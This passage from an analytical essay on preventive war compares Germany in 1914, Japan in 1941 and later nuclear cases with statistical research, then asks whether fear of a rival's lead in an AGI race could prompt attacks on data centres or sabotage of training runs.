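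But a failed meeting would have done the United States little harm, apart from alarming China. It might have used up several weeks of the season in which Japan could make its landings. Nakagawa (2010), in *Japan-U.S. Trade and Rethinking the Point of No Return*, argues that Roosevelt had already decided to confront Japan and was using the talks to gain time. This would explain why he kept talking, but not why he turned down a meeting that could have gained him more time.

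### The temporary agreement and the Hull note

On 20 November Nomura and a special envoy, Saburo Kurusu, presented Plan B. Kurusu said it built on Nomura's earlier suggestion to return to the situation before Japan moved into southern Indochina, according to the State Department's *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941) for that day.

The Americans had a similar idea. In *President Roosevelt to the Secretary of State*, Roosevelt had sketched a six-month truce in a few lines. Japan would also have to promise not to invoke the Tripartite Pact, even if the United States entered the war in Europe. Hull's State Department turned this into a draft agreement that would lapse after three months unless both sides renewed it, and attached a proposal for a permanent settlement.

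| | Japanese forces | Trade and oil | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | Leave southern Indochina at once and the rest after peace with China | Trade as before the freeze, with the oil Japan required | United States not to hinder Japan's efforts to make peace |
| Roosevelt's sketch | No more troops to Indochina, the Manchurian border or the south | Some oil and rice at once, more later | United States to introduce the two sides but stay out of their talks |
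| Three-month draft | Leave southern Indochina and keep at most 25,000 men in the north | Oil for civilian needs, month by month | Talks possible in the Philippines |
| Hull note | Leave all of Indochina and China | Normal trade and a new trade treaty | Japan to support only Chiang's government |

The three-month draft still differed a good deal from Plan B, especially on oil. But Marshall and the other military chiefs had been requesting about three months to prepare, and Hull never presented the draft.

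China's objections were probably the main reason. Hull's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1941) records that he briefed the Chinese ambassador on 18 November but left out the temporary arrangement, which he had discussed with the British. Chiang learned of it a few days later and protested strongly. Churchill cabled Roosevelt to ask whether Chiang was not having "a very thin diet". TIME's *The Crisis* reported that telegrams were pouring into Hull's office urging him not to sell China "down the river". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that he told Roosevelt on 26 November about a large Japanese convoy heading south, and that Roosevelt was furious at what he saw as bad faith.

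That afternoon Hull gave the envoys only the proposal for a permanent settlement. The State Department's *Document Handed by the Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Nomura)* (1941) opens with a joint declaration that neither country had territorial designs in the Pacific. Kurusu asked whether this was the answer to Japan's request for a temporary agreement. Hull blamed turmoil in public opinion in both countries, according to the State Department record of the meeting. America's friends were also surprised. Richard Casey, the Australian minister in Washington, reported in *Mr R.G. Casey, Minister to the United States, to Mr John Curtin* that the note left out the truce and that neither he nor the British ambassador could find out more.

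Hull denied after the war that the note was an ultimatum. It set no deadline, and its heading described it as tentative. In a statement he handed over with it, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute (1941), Hull presented the note as an attempt to bridge the American draft of June and the Japanese draft of September. But he had read intercepted messages showing that Tokyo would act if it had no agreement by the end of November, and he could hardly have expected four days to be enough to reach a settlement for the whole Pacific. Iriye recounts that Hull told Stimson the matter was now in Stimson's hands.

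American leaders gave up the delay their own military wanted because they feared its effect on their ally China. If Chiang had lost heart and made peace, Japan could have moved a large part of its army elsewhere, and American shipyards could not have replaced the Chinese soldiers tying it down. Sazonov had reasoned in much the same way about Serbia.

### Sanctions and Japan's deadline

The threat of an oil cut-off gave Japan a reason to be cautious only while it still had a supply to protect. Record reports that in October 1940 Roosevelt told Hull that a cut-off would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. In July 1941 Roosevelt described the freeze to his interior secretary, Harold Ickes, as a noose that he could "jerk" now and then. Officials then enforced it strictly. Record estimates that the American, British and Dutch measures destroyed between half and three quarters of Japan's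 foreign trade. In early November Grew warned that Japan might risk "national hara kiri" rather than give in.

The embargo therefore left Japan with a deadline months away instead of a decline over several years, the kind of sudden loss that led to war in the two-state example. American reinforcements had a similar effect. Roosevelt kept the fleet at Pearl Harbor and sent long-range bombers to the Philippines to deter an attack, but Imperial General Headquarters cited the growth of Allied bases as a reason to attack before March.

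A serious argument against a softer line is that the Americans had already tried one. According to Nakagawa's trade figures, American sales of crude and refined oil to Japan rose from about $28 million in 1936 to $51 million in 1940. In those years Japan invaded most of eastern China, joined the Tripartite Pact and occupied northern Indochina. Restrictions on aviation fuel and scrap metal had not stopped it. With more oil, Japan could have continued the war in China, built up its reserve and attacked later, or turned north against the Soviet Union.

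Roosevelt's main aim that summer was to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, and the embargo may also have helped him achieve it. On 9 August, two weeks after the freeze, the Japanese army gave up its plan to attack in 1941. It had other reasons, including the number of Soviet troops still in Siberia, but the loss of American oil made a move south more urgent, and so made an attack on the Dutch East Indies more likely.

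Roosevelt's original idea of reducing oil sales might have been a better way to gain time. If Japan had enough oil for 24 months without imports, and the United States had supplied half of what it used, the reserve would have lasted 48 months. Japan could not have added to its stock, but it would have had no reason to fear running out in 1942. It would still have feared the American fleet, as it had since 1940 without going to war. Americans would have had to accept that some of the oil would go to Japan's army in China. Few wanted to by the autumn of 1941, and Ickes even favoured a preventive war against Japan.

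### Which promises could Japan and the United States have believed?

An American promise to keep selling oil would have been hard to believe, because officials could stop the sales by refusing the next licence. The three-month draft made this worse by releasing oil only month by month. Washington could have made the promise credible by delivering a year's supply in advance, but that would have given Japan the means to fight for another year. Record adds that once the Japanese had given up China, they would have had no guarantee against further demands, such as withdrawal from Manchuria or even Korea.

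Japan's promises were also hard to trust. It offered to move its troops from southern to northern Indochina, but they could have returned within days. No one could have tested a promise to ignore the Tripartite Pact until Germany and the United States were at war. But a short truce would not have needed much trust, because American and British aircraft could have watched for convoys, the Americans could have stopped the oil if Japan broke the terms, and neither side would have given up much in three months. Distrust made such a truce difficult, but the Americans dropped it mainly for the sake of China.

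Trust would not have settled the dispute over China. Japan's army intended to keep troops there for decades, while the Americans wanted them out and expected China to help fight Japan if war came. Each side understood the other's position reasonably well. Iriye notes that the two governments had nearly agreed on South-East Asia before Hull's note brought China back into the discussion. In 1941 incompatible aims did more than distrust to prevent a lasting settlement, whereas Germany and Russia were not competing over anything comparable in 1914.

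## How often closing windows lead to war

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are the usual examples of closing windows because both countries went to war. Historians who work backwards from a war will often find leaders who feared decline, but they learn much less about how often leaders with the same fear kept the peace. The two wars therefore cannot show how often that fear leads to war.

### The problem with starting from wars

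A study of wars alone cannot show whether fear of decline makes war more likely, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Suppose that leaders feared decline before eight out of ten wars, and that another 200 crises ended peacefully. If leaders feared decline in 160 of the peaceful crises, war followed in 8 of 168 cases with the fear and 2 of 42 without it. Both rates are about 5 per cent, so the fear made no difference. If leaders feared decline in only 40 of the peaceful crises, war followed in 17 per cent of cases with the fear (8 of 48) and about 1 per cent without it (2 of 162).

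The political scientist Graham Allison found sixteen cases in the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. That rate may overstate the danger, because people tend to remember rivalries that led to wars. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes one of his peaceful cases, the rivalry between Spain and Portugal. Columbus's voyages changed the balance between them almost overnight, and a rumour that Portugal was preparing a fleet made war look likely. Both kingdoms remembered fighting for five years in the 1470s with little result, and in 1494 they divided the new lands by treaty.

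Some crises are also better documented than others. In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, Jervis notes that people argue about responsibility mainly for wars that end badly for everyone. Few scholars agonise over who caused the Franco-Prussian War, which Prussia won quickly. But because people argued over who was to blame for the war in 1914, governments published huge collections of papers on that July, and historians have searched them ever since. Generals may have made similar remarks in years that nobody has studied as closely.

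The two wars can still show how fear of decline influenced a decision, since that depends on what happened inside each government, but they can't show which of their common features mattered most. Military officers were very influential in both Berlin and Tokyo, for example, but they also were in Germany in 1875, 1887 and 1905, when the government rejected preventive wars.

### What the statistics show

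In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow used historical cases to examine whether states attack when they have a temporary military advantage. Americans were then arguing about whether Soviet missiles had opened a "window of vulnerability". Lebow doubted that a military advantage was enough to make leaders attack. But Levy points out that Lebow looked more at states with a favourable balance than at states afraid of losing one. A government that expects to stay ahead has no reason to attack soon.

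In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) ran what he described as the first general statistical test. He set a rule for deciding when a state had a preventive motive, checked how often the motive was present when wars began, and estimated whether it made war more likely. The motive was present in many wars but did not consistently affect the probability of war. This matches the first version of the example above, where leaders feared decline about as often in peace as before wars.

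Bell and Johnson (2015) reached a different result in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. They built a statistical model to predict each state's future power, and from that estimated its future chance of winning a war. The better a state's predicted chances, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. This is probably the better test because it uses a forecast, but the leaders may have had a different forecast from the researchers'. For example, a model based on steel output and army size would probably miss the change in German opinion of Russia between 1912 and 1914.

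*Commitment Problems*, an online teaching chapter, measures shifts in power between pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 by comparing the ratio of their capabilities in one year with the ratio in the next. If two states are equal one year and one is 25 per cent stronger the next, the old ratio is 0.8 of the new one and the shift is 0.2. The average shift was 0.08. Larger shifts went with more military disputes in the year before, but the effect was negligible in practice. The measure assumes that leaders correctly forecast the next year's figures, and it looks only one year ahead, whereas German generals in 1914 were worried about 1917.

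The chapter uses a commonly used index of national power that combines population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, soldiers and military spending. The index leaves out oil reserves, railway lines and nuclear weapons. Japan could therefore run out of fuel, or a government could be a year from its first bomb, without much change in the score.

Researchers also have to decide which states to compare. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) discusses a study by Gartzke and Westerwinter in which expected changes in capabilities made war more likely, while similar interests made it less likely. The paper objects that such studies treat each pair of states as independent of the others. Germany attacked France in 1914 largely because it expected to fight Russia, so counting those as two separate wars would exaggerate the evidence. Kim and Morrow argued in 1992 that measures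 of shifting power should include allies, which also matters because a war between two states can depend on other states.

Kim and Morrow also argued that a predictable shift in power need not lead to war, because the declining state can grant more of the rising state's demands as the rising state grows stronger. They saw no special danger in the moment when the two states become equal in power. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, agrees about equality but thinks the risk of preventive conflict is higher when the declining state starts out much stronger, because a smaller shift is then enough to make bargaining fail.

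The earlier two-state example gives some support to Schub's argument that a stronger state will fight over a smaller decline. If the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning now, it fights when it expects that chance to fall by more than about 0.07. If it has a 0.9 chance, the threshold is just over 0.03. Schub adds that a strong state may expect a war to do it less harm, and that people give extra weight to outcomes that are nearly certain. He applies the argument to states at an early stage of nuclear development. Levy's view that very strong states worry less about decline fits 1914 better, while Schub's fits attacks on small nuclear programmes.

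Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, seems to contradict Schub. He examined 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 and classified a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state that accepted the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate was that 29 per cent of the wars fit this definition, and the attackers in those wars had less than half the power of their targets. But he counted only wars with more than a thousand battle deaths, which leaves out cases where a strong state bombs a reactor and no larger war follows. His definition also excludes attacks by states that feared decline but wanted an empire too, so he may have missed some of the most important cases. Because he looked only at wars, his 29 per cent doesn't measure how often closing windows lead to war.

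Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, studied twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, including some that passed peacefully. He argued that war was likely when the declining state planned to win quickly without wearing the enemy down (a manoeuvre strategy). States that planned for a war of attrition let the shift pass. Twelve cases are few, and a government that already wants a war has reason to choose a plan for a quick victory. Still, his explanation fits Germany very well.

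Even a perfect count of observed shifts in power would miss some of the effect, because if the threat of attack deters a state from arming, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, the shift never happens. Researchers have found some evidence that expected shifts raise the risk of conflict, but nobody has a reliable figure for the proportion that end in war.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and it kept a large lead for years afterwards. Some Americans wanted to use this advantage. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any power it didn't trust make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace.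 President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and the air force soon suspended the head of its war college for talking about bombing Soviet nuclear sites.

The argument also included a date, much as it did in Berlin. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, warned that by about 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to seriously harm the United States. The paper nevertheless rejected preventive war, because such a war would be morally repugnant to many Americans and probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender.

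The United States had a strong military reason not to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. It had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948. A committee under General Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949 that the planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. By the time the United States had thousands of bombs, the Soviet Union could use its own against American allies and some American cities.

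Marc Trachtenberg finds in *A "Wasting Asset"* that worry about the shrinking lead was widespread inside the American government in these years. Eisenhower was still weighing preventive war in the 1953 letter quoted earlier. His administration formally rejected it in 1954, and that August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone gives more weight to a moral objection to preventive war. That objection is hard to separate from the military doubts, since both were reasons not to attack and NSC 68 gave both. American officials' belief that they could bear to wait seems just as important. They expected the United States to have a larger economy and richer allies than the Soviet Union even after it lost its nuclear monopoly, and George Kennan, who first set out the policy of containment, expected Soviet power to mellow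 or break up. Moltke and Nagano had no comparable hope. The case may bear on AGI, since Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a war to preserve a monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one.

### The Chinese bomb

China was a much easier target in 1963. It had no nuclear weapons, could not reach the United States, and had quarrelled with its Soviet ally. President Kennedy was worried enough about China's nuclear programme to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would act against it or accept an American attempt to do so. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

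Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff argued against a strike on China's nuclear programme. He expected China to have a small arsenal that would not change the balance in Asia much, because the United States would remain far stronger. He also thought that bombing would probably only delay the programme, and that the Americans might not find all of it. On 15 September 1964, a month before China tested a bomb, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation.

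The doubts about intelligence were justified. American analysts had underestimated the progress of China's enrichment plant and expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A raid on the known sites might have left China with a bomb anyway and a new reason to use it as a threat. The November election probably made Johnson more cautious, since he was portraying his opponent as reckless. But his officials' main argument was that the Chinese bomb mattered less than Kennedy had feared.

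### Britain gives way to the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century. Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, wrote in 1901 that the Americans could build a navy as large as Britain's, and then a larger one, if they chose to pay for it. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote in 1902 that Britain had missed its chance forty years earlier, when it could have intervened in the American Civil War and reduced the United States to a manageable size.

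Britain made concessions instead. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border after American threats in 1895, gave up its claim to share control of a canal through Central America in 1901, and lost most of a dispute over Alaska's border in 1903. It then reduced its naval forces in the western Atlantic. None of this threatened the British Isles or India.

A war with the United States would have been a poor way for Britain to stop its decline. The Royal Navy could have blockaded American ports, but the Americans could have invaded Canada, and Britain bought much of its wheat and cotton from the United States. Russia, France and later Germany were nearer and more dangerous. American growth was also slow, and there was no obvious date after which Britain could no longer fight.

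In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller argued that leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. He argued that declining democracies had instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending partly on the rising state's type of government. Britain's concessions to another democracy and the American alliances against the Soviet Union both fit this pattern.

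The rule has not held up well since. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is hard to reconcile with it. The Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) suggested that an American invasion of Iraq would be the first preventive war fought by a democracy, and the United States invaded the next month. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* also classes that war as preventive, aimed at nuclear weapons that Iraq turned out not to be building. Democratic government may make leaders slower to start a preventive war, but it doesn't always stop them.

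### Bombing nuclear programmes

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little in reply. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium, but Iraq then started a secret and much larger effort to enrich uranium. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) argues that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack helped create one. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme. The raid may have delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb, but Israel also lost track of what Iraq was doing.

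In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that North Korea had helped to build. The Israeli government did not admit responsibility until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny that he had lost a reactor and avoid pressure to retaliate. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another reactor. This was probably the most successful of the strikes. The programme depended on a single building and on foreign help, so it was unusually easy to stop.

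Iran's programme was larger and more dispersed. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* concludes that American and Israeli strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges operating at Natanz and Fordow, along with Iran's only plant for converting uranium into gas. But nearly 4,000 others had not been running and may be salvageable. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Most of it is thought to be buried at Isfahan.

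Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. Early in 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency could not tell whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to JNS's *IAEA: Unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after June war* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. President Trump said he had to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon, but that October the agency's director told the Security Council he had seen no repairs to the damaged sites since June 2025. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that American intelligence had reached a similar conclusion.

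This is close to what Debs and Monteiro's model predicts. The attackers had less information after the first strikes than before, and Iran could not prove it wasn't rebuilding. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons. He said Iran was building missiles and drones as a shield around its nuclear programme, which is a closing-window argument. He also said Israel was about to strike and Iran would have retaliated against Americans, which is closer to pre-emption.

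Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it could do damage in other ways. It fired missiles at Israel and the Gulf states and threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil. In late August traffic there was still only 5 to 15 per cent of normal, according to The Standard's *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz*. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports at least 8,000 deaths. In mid-November the two sides were still exchanging attacks in the Gulf, and Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

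A strike is tempting when the target cannot retaliate in kind, because the attacker can start small and, it hopes, stop when it likes. Israel did this to Iraq and Syria, which had little choice but to accept it. North Korea had no proven nuclear weapon in 1994 either, but its artillery could hit Seoul, and President Clinton's government accepted a deal instead of bombing its reactor. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied attacks that governments considered and attacks they carried out between 1941 and 2000. Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their interests were very different, or when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. These conditions affect how threatening the programme looks, while the prospect of retaliation affects whether a government thinks the risk of attacking is acceptable.

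### What separates the windows states used

The table compares what leaders expected when they decided. It compresses a good deal of disagreement within each government.

| Case | If they waited | If they attacked | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914: war | Unable to fight Russia and France together | Defeat France in about forty days | A long war, which most leaders discounted |
| Japan, 1941: war | No oil and a much weaker fleet | Seize the southern oil fields within months | A long war that Japan would probably lose |
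| United States and Soviet bomb, 1945–54: no attack | Vulnerable, but with a larger economy and strong allies | Great damage without surrender | Invasion of Western Europe, later nuclear attack |
| United States and Chinese bomb, 1964: no attack | A small Chinese arsenal | A delay of uncertain length | A wider conflict in Asia |
| Britain and American growth, 1895–1903: concessions | Less influence in the Americas | No lasting effect on American growth | Loss of Canada and danger in Europe |
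| Israel and Iraq, 1981: strike | A hostile nuclear power nearby | Destroy one reactor | Little |

The size of the expected shift in power does not reliably distinguish the cases that led to an attack from those that did not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, while the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb, although the Soviet bomb changed American security more than one Iraqi reactor changed Israel's. Britain did not fight to stop American growth, which eventually reduced it to a junior partner. A good chance of winning does not distinguish the cases well either, since the United States had a better chance in 1947 than Japan had when it attacked in 1941.

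Leaders attacked before the window closed when they thought waiting would leave them in an intolerable position and saw something specific they could capture or destroy to prevent it. Germany hoped to defeat France while Russia was still slow to mobilise, Japan wanted to capture oil fields, and Israel could bomb a reactor. No raid or short campaign could have stopped American industry from growing, and American planners doubted that bombing could disarm the Soviet Union. China's nuclear plants were a specific target, but Johnson's advisers thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

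Fear of retaliation restrained leaders who thought waiting was bearable, but it did much less to restrain Japan's leaders, who expected ruin either way. The belief that conflict or submission is unavoidable is therefore particularly dangerous, because it removes the main reason for caution. This comparison rests on a handful of cases, though, and historians know about most of the peaceful ones because somebody in government proposed an attack. Leaders may have seen the balance of power moving against them in an unknown number of other cases where nobody suggested war.

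## Who might fear a closing window in an AGI race

In a race for AGI, a government could face an intolerable future and have a specific target to attack, as in the earlier cases that led to an attack. The first state to build AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. A government that expected a rival to gain such a lead would face something worse than what Moltke feared by 1917, because it could not hope to recover later. It could attack the rival's data centres.

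Most versions of this argument depend on speed. AI systems may eventually do most of the work of designing better ones, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive advantage may be technically impossible, since its holder would also have to protect itself against retaliation. But a rival that believed such an advantage was possible might still attack.

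### Which state would be declining

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out why China might see itself as the declining state. On its account, China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. But the danger would come from the gap between the two countries' systems rather than from any single threshold, so China would probably be safe if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones.

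A state that already had AGI could also see itself as declining, because it would lose its monopoly when a rival caught up. The table compares both situations with 1914 and 1941.

| | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 | State behind in the AGI race | State with the only AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it fears | A Russian army too strong to fight | No oil and a much weaker fleet | A rival's decisive strategic advantage | A hostile rival with AGI of its own |
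| What it can count | Army corps, railway lines, days to mobilise | Months of oil, tons of warships | Chips, data centres, test scores | The same, plus evidence of theft or copying |
| What sets the deadline | Completion of the Great Programme | The oil reserve and the winter weather | Signs of an intelligence explosion | The rival's first comparable system |
| What it would attack | France, then Russia | The southern oil fields and the forces guarding them | Data centres, power plants and training runs | The same |

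AI capability is much harder to measure than military strength was in 1914 or 1941. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who was ahead, and each might expect to win a war. One of them might also have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. It is just as hard to tell when the window would close. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AGI might arrive gradually and that nobody might be able to observe its arrival.

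A government may also misjudge who controls the technology. Private companies are building the most advanced systems in the United States. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as evidence of American state power.

Chinese leaders do not yet seem to see a closing window. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is less central there than in Silicon Valley. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough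 to believe it can catch up. In the two-state example, a declining state that expected to recover chose to wait.

### Why the leader may be more tempted

Burdette and Demelash studied the danger of preventive war over AGI for RAND, an American research institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their framework's four variables in his newsletter. The first is how large, rapid and lasting a shift in power leaders expect. The second is how well the available forms of attack would work, and the third is how much the attacker would lose by using them. The fourth is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict too, which fits Fearon's account of the commitment problem.

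They expect the risk to be highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to have it will keep its lead. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that would ruin them anyway. They write that leaders in that case "might roll the iron dice" (quoted by Clark in *Import AI 430*). Bethmann Hollweg used the same image on 1 August 1914.

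A government's leaders must hold several beliefs at once before it reaches that point. Suppose there are four: that the shift will be decisive, that the rival is hostile, that an attack would work, and that it would not escalate. If each belief had an even chance and were independent of the others, leaders would hold all four only one time in sixteen. In practice the beliefs are not independent, because people who are convinced of the danger are tempted to believe in a remedy, as the German General Staff believed in a quick victory over France.

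Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. Both conclusions remain in the published version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Because they are judgements about imagined situations, they do not establish how probable an attack is.

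The four variables suggest why a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than the period before AGI exists. Before AGI, a government would have to attack on the basis of a forecast that many of its own officials doubted, and it might still hope to catch up. A government that had AGI would know what it could do. It might also be able to use AGI to find targets, disable defences and limit its own losses in an attack.

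The two-state example gives the same result with plausible numbers. A state with a 0.25 chance of winning now and 0.05 later chose to wait, and a state without AGI could well be that weak. Suppose instead that a state with the only AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning now, which will fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. War now is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to it, and the most generous peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 3.7, so it would attack. It would prefer war as long as war cost each side less than 8, compared with 5 in the original example.

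German leaders in 1914 and Japanese leaders in 1941 expected a larger rival to leave them behind, while a state with the only AGI would fear losing its lead and becoming equal. Equality ought to be easier to accept than inferiority, and the United States did not fight to keep its nuclear monopoly. An AGI monopolist would have a stronger motive to fight if it expected its rival to overtake it, or thought that two states with AGI could not deter each other.

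CNAS takes the possibility of an American attack seriously enough to recommend an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote its report, thinks the government should even consider bombing the data centres behind a Chinese system, possibly before it was complete. Data centres are already targets in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. CNAS also recommends preparing to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would be a much less dangerous way to end a Chinese monopoly than bombing.

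### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of attack will prevent a bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in its training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They expect rivals to act whether or not the leading state can control its AI, because either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival.

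Debs and Monteiro's model gives this proposal some support, but only if governments can follow each other's progress. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not how capable the AI system inside it is.

In a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal, and Mazarr later restated their main objections. They doubt that intelligence gathering would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack. They also think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it, and could then block an attack. Both governments would be watching for a danger they could not define, ready to strike at any moment.

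Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the reasoning behind nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM would instead require each side to be ready to strike first. This objection is convincing for air strikes and missiles but weaker for minor sabotage, since a state could interfere with a training run without starting a war. However, minor sabotage might only delay a well-defended project.

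*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of formal games. In these games, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and pre-emptive strikes make the situation less stable. When Root adds dangers that would harm both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to limit the spread of the technology becomes possible. These results follow from the payoffs in the model, so they show how the incentives could work but are not evidence of what either government intends.

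In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the danger of preventive war to argue against racing at all. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival would have a strong reason to attack before it was built. The belief that makes the race look necessary therefore also makes it extremely dangerous. They would prefer both countries to agree not to build superintelligence. Mazarr could reply that this reason to attack disappears if no single breakthrough brings a decisive advantage. But a government that believed this would also have less reason to race.

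Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians are likely to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either one attacking over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

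They also think whoever won the race might lose control of the AI. This should make racing less attractive, since the winner could end up with nothing. But it gives a rival another reason to attack, because a superintelligence that nobody controlled would threaten every country. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who rate preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and Demelash among those who rate it least likely.

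### If AGI arrives gradually

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps. It would advance faster in some fields than in others, and many discoveries would take years to turn into goods or weapons. On this view, no government would face a single moment when its rival was about to become unbeatable. The two-state example supports this view, since the declining state had no reason to fight when it lost power gradually.

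A slow transition might still be dangerous if it left governments uncertain for a long time. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that reaching AGI faster could make the balance more stable by shortening the ambiguous period before it. Her argument depends on both governments finding what they learn acceptable, because clear evidence that one side was far ahead would give the other a much better reason to attack.

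What leaders believe about speed could matter as much as the actual speed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first state to have it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Clark warns that advisers who persuade leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may also make a preventive attack more likely.

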